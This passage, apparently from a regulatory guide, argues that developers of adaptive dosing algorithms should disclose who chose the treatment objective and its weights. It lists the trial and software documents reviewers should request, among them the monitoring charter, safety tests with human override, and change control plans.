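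A useful rule would require developers to disclose the objective, explain who chose it and show which reasonable weights would change the dose. Forcing every developer to include one preference weight would be a poor solution, because it would impose an average on patients who disagree. For software used to treat individuals, reviewers should also ask how a patient can change the weights or refuse a recommendation.

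### Documents to request

The trial documents below largely follow E20. The requests about objectives and preferences go beyond it.

| Document | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| **For any dosing algorithm** | |
| Statement of the objective | Outcomes, weights and limits; who chose them; known harms that have no weight |
| Measurement plan | Length of follow-up; patients' own ratings; treatment of late toxicities and missing answers |
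| Preference evidence | Whom the developers asked, how much their answers differed, and which weights would change the dose |
| List of prohibitions | Doses and treatments that no predicted benefit can make available, including those a patient has refused |
| **Before a trial** | |
| Rationale for adapting | A fair comparison with a fixed design |
| Adaptation rule | What can change and when; reasons that could justify a departure |
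| Statistical analysis plan | Control of Type I error; correction for bias; results without borrowed data |
| Simulation report and code | Late harms, time trends and wrong assumptions among the scenarios; enough simulated trials |
| Monitoring committee's charter | Members' independence; who can see interim results |
| Consent form | How doses or allocation odds may change, and which outcomes change them |
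| **After a trial** | |
| Interim results and committee minutes | Decisions made, departures from the rule and the reasons for them |
| Data access records | Who saw unblinded results, and when |
| Comparison of trial stages | Differences in participants, care or outcomes before and after each change |
| **For dosing software** | |
| Intended use and device class | Which patients and drugs it covers; whether it advises or acts |
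| Clinical evidence | Results from patients whose care the software guided, not only estimates from old records |
| Safety tests | Dose caps, sensor failures, fallback mode and human override |
| Change control plan and version history | Permitted updates, pass marks, limits on dose changes and a way to restore the old version |
| Monitoring plan | Overrides, late harms and results by patient group; conditions for withdrawing the software |
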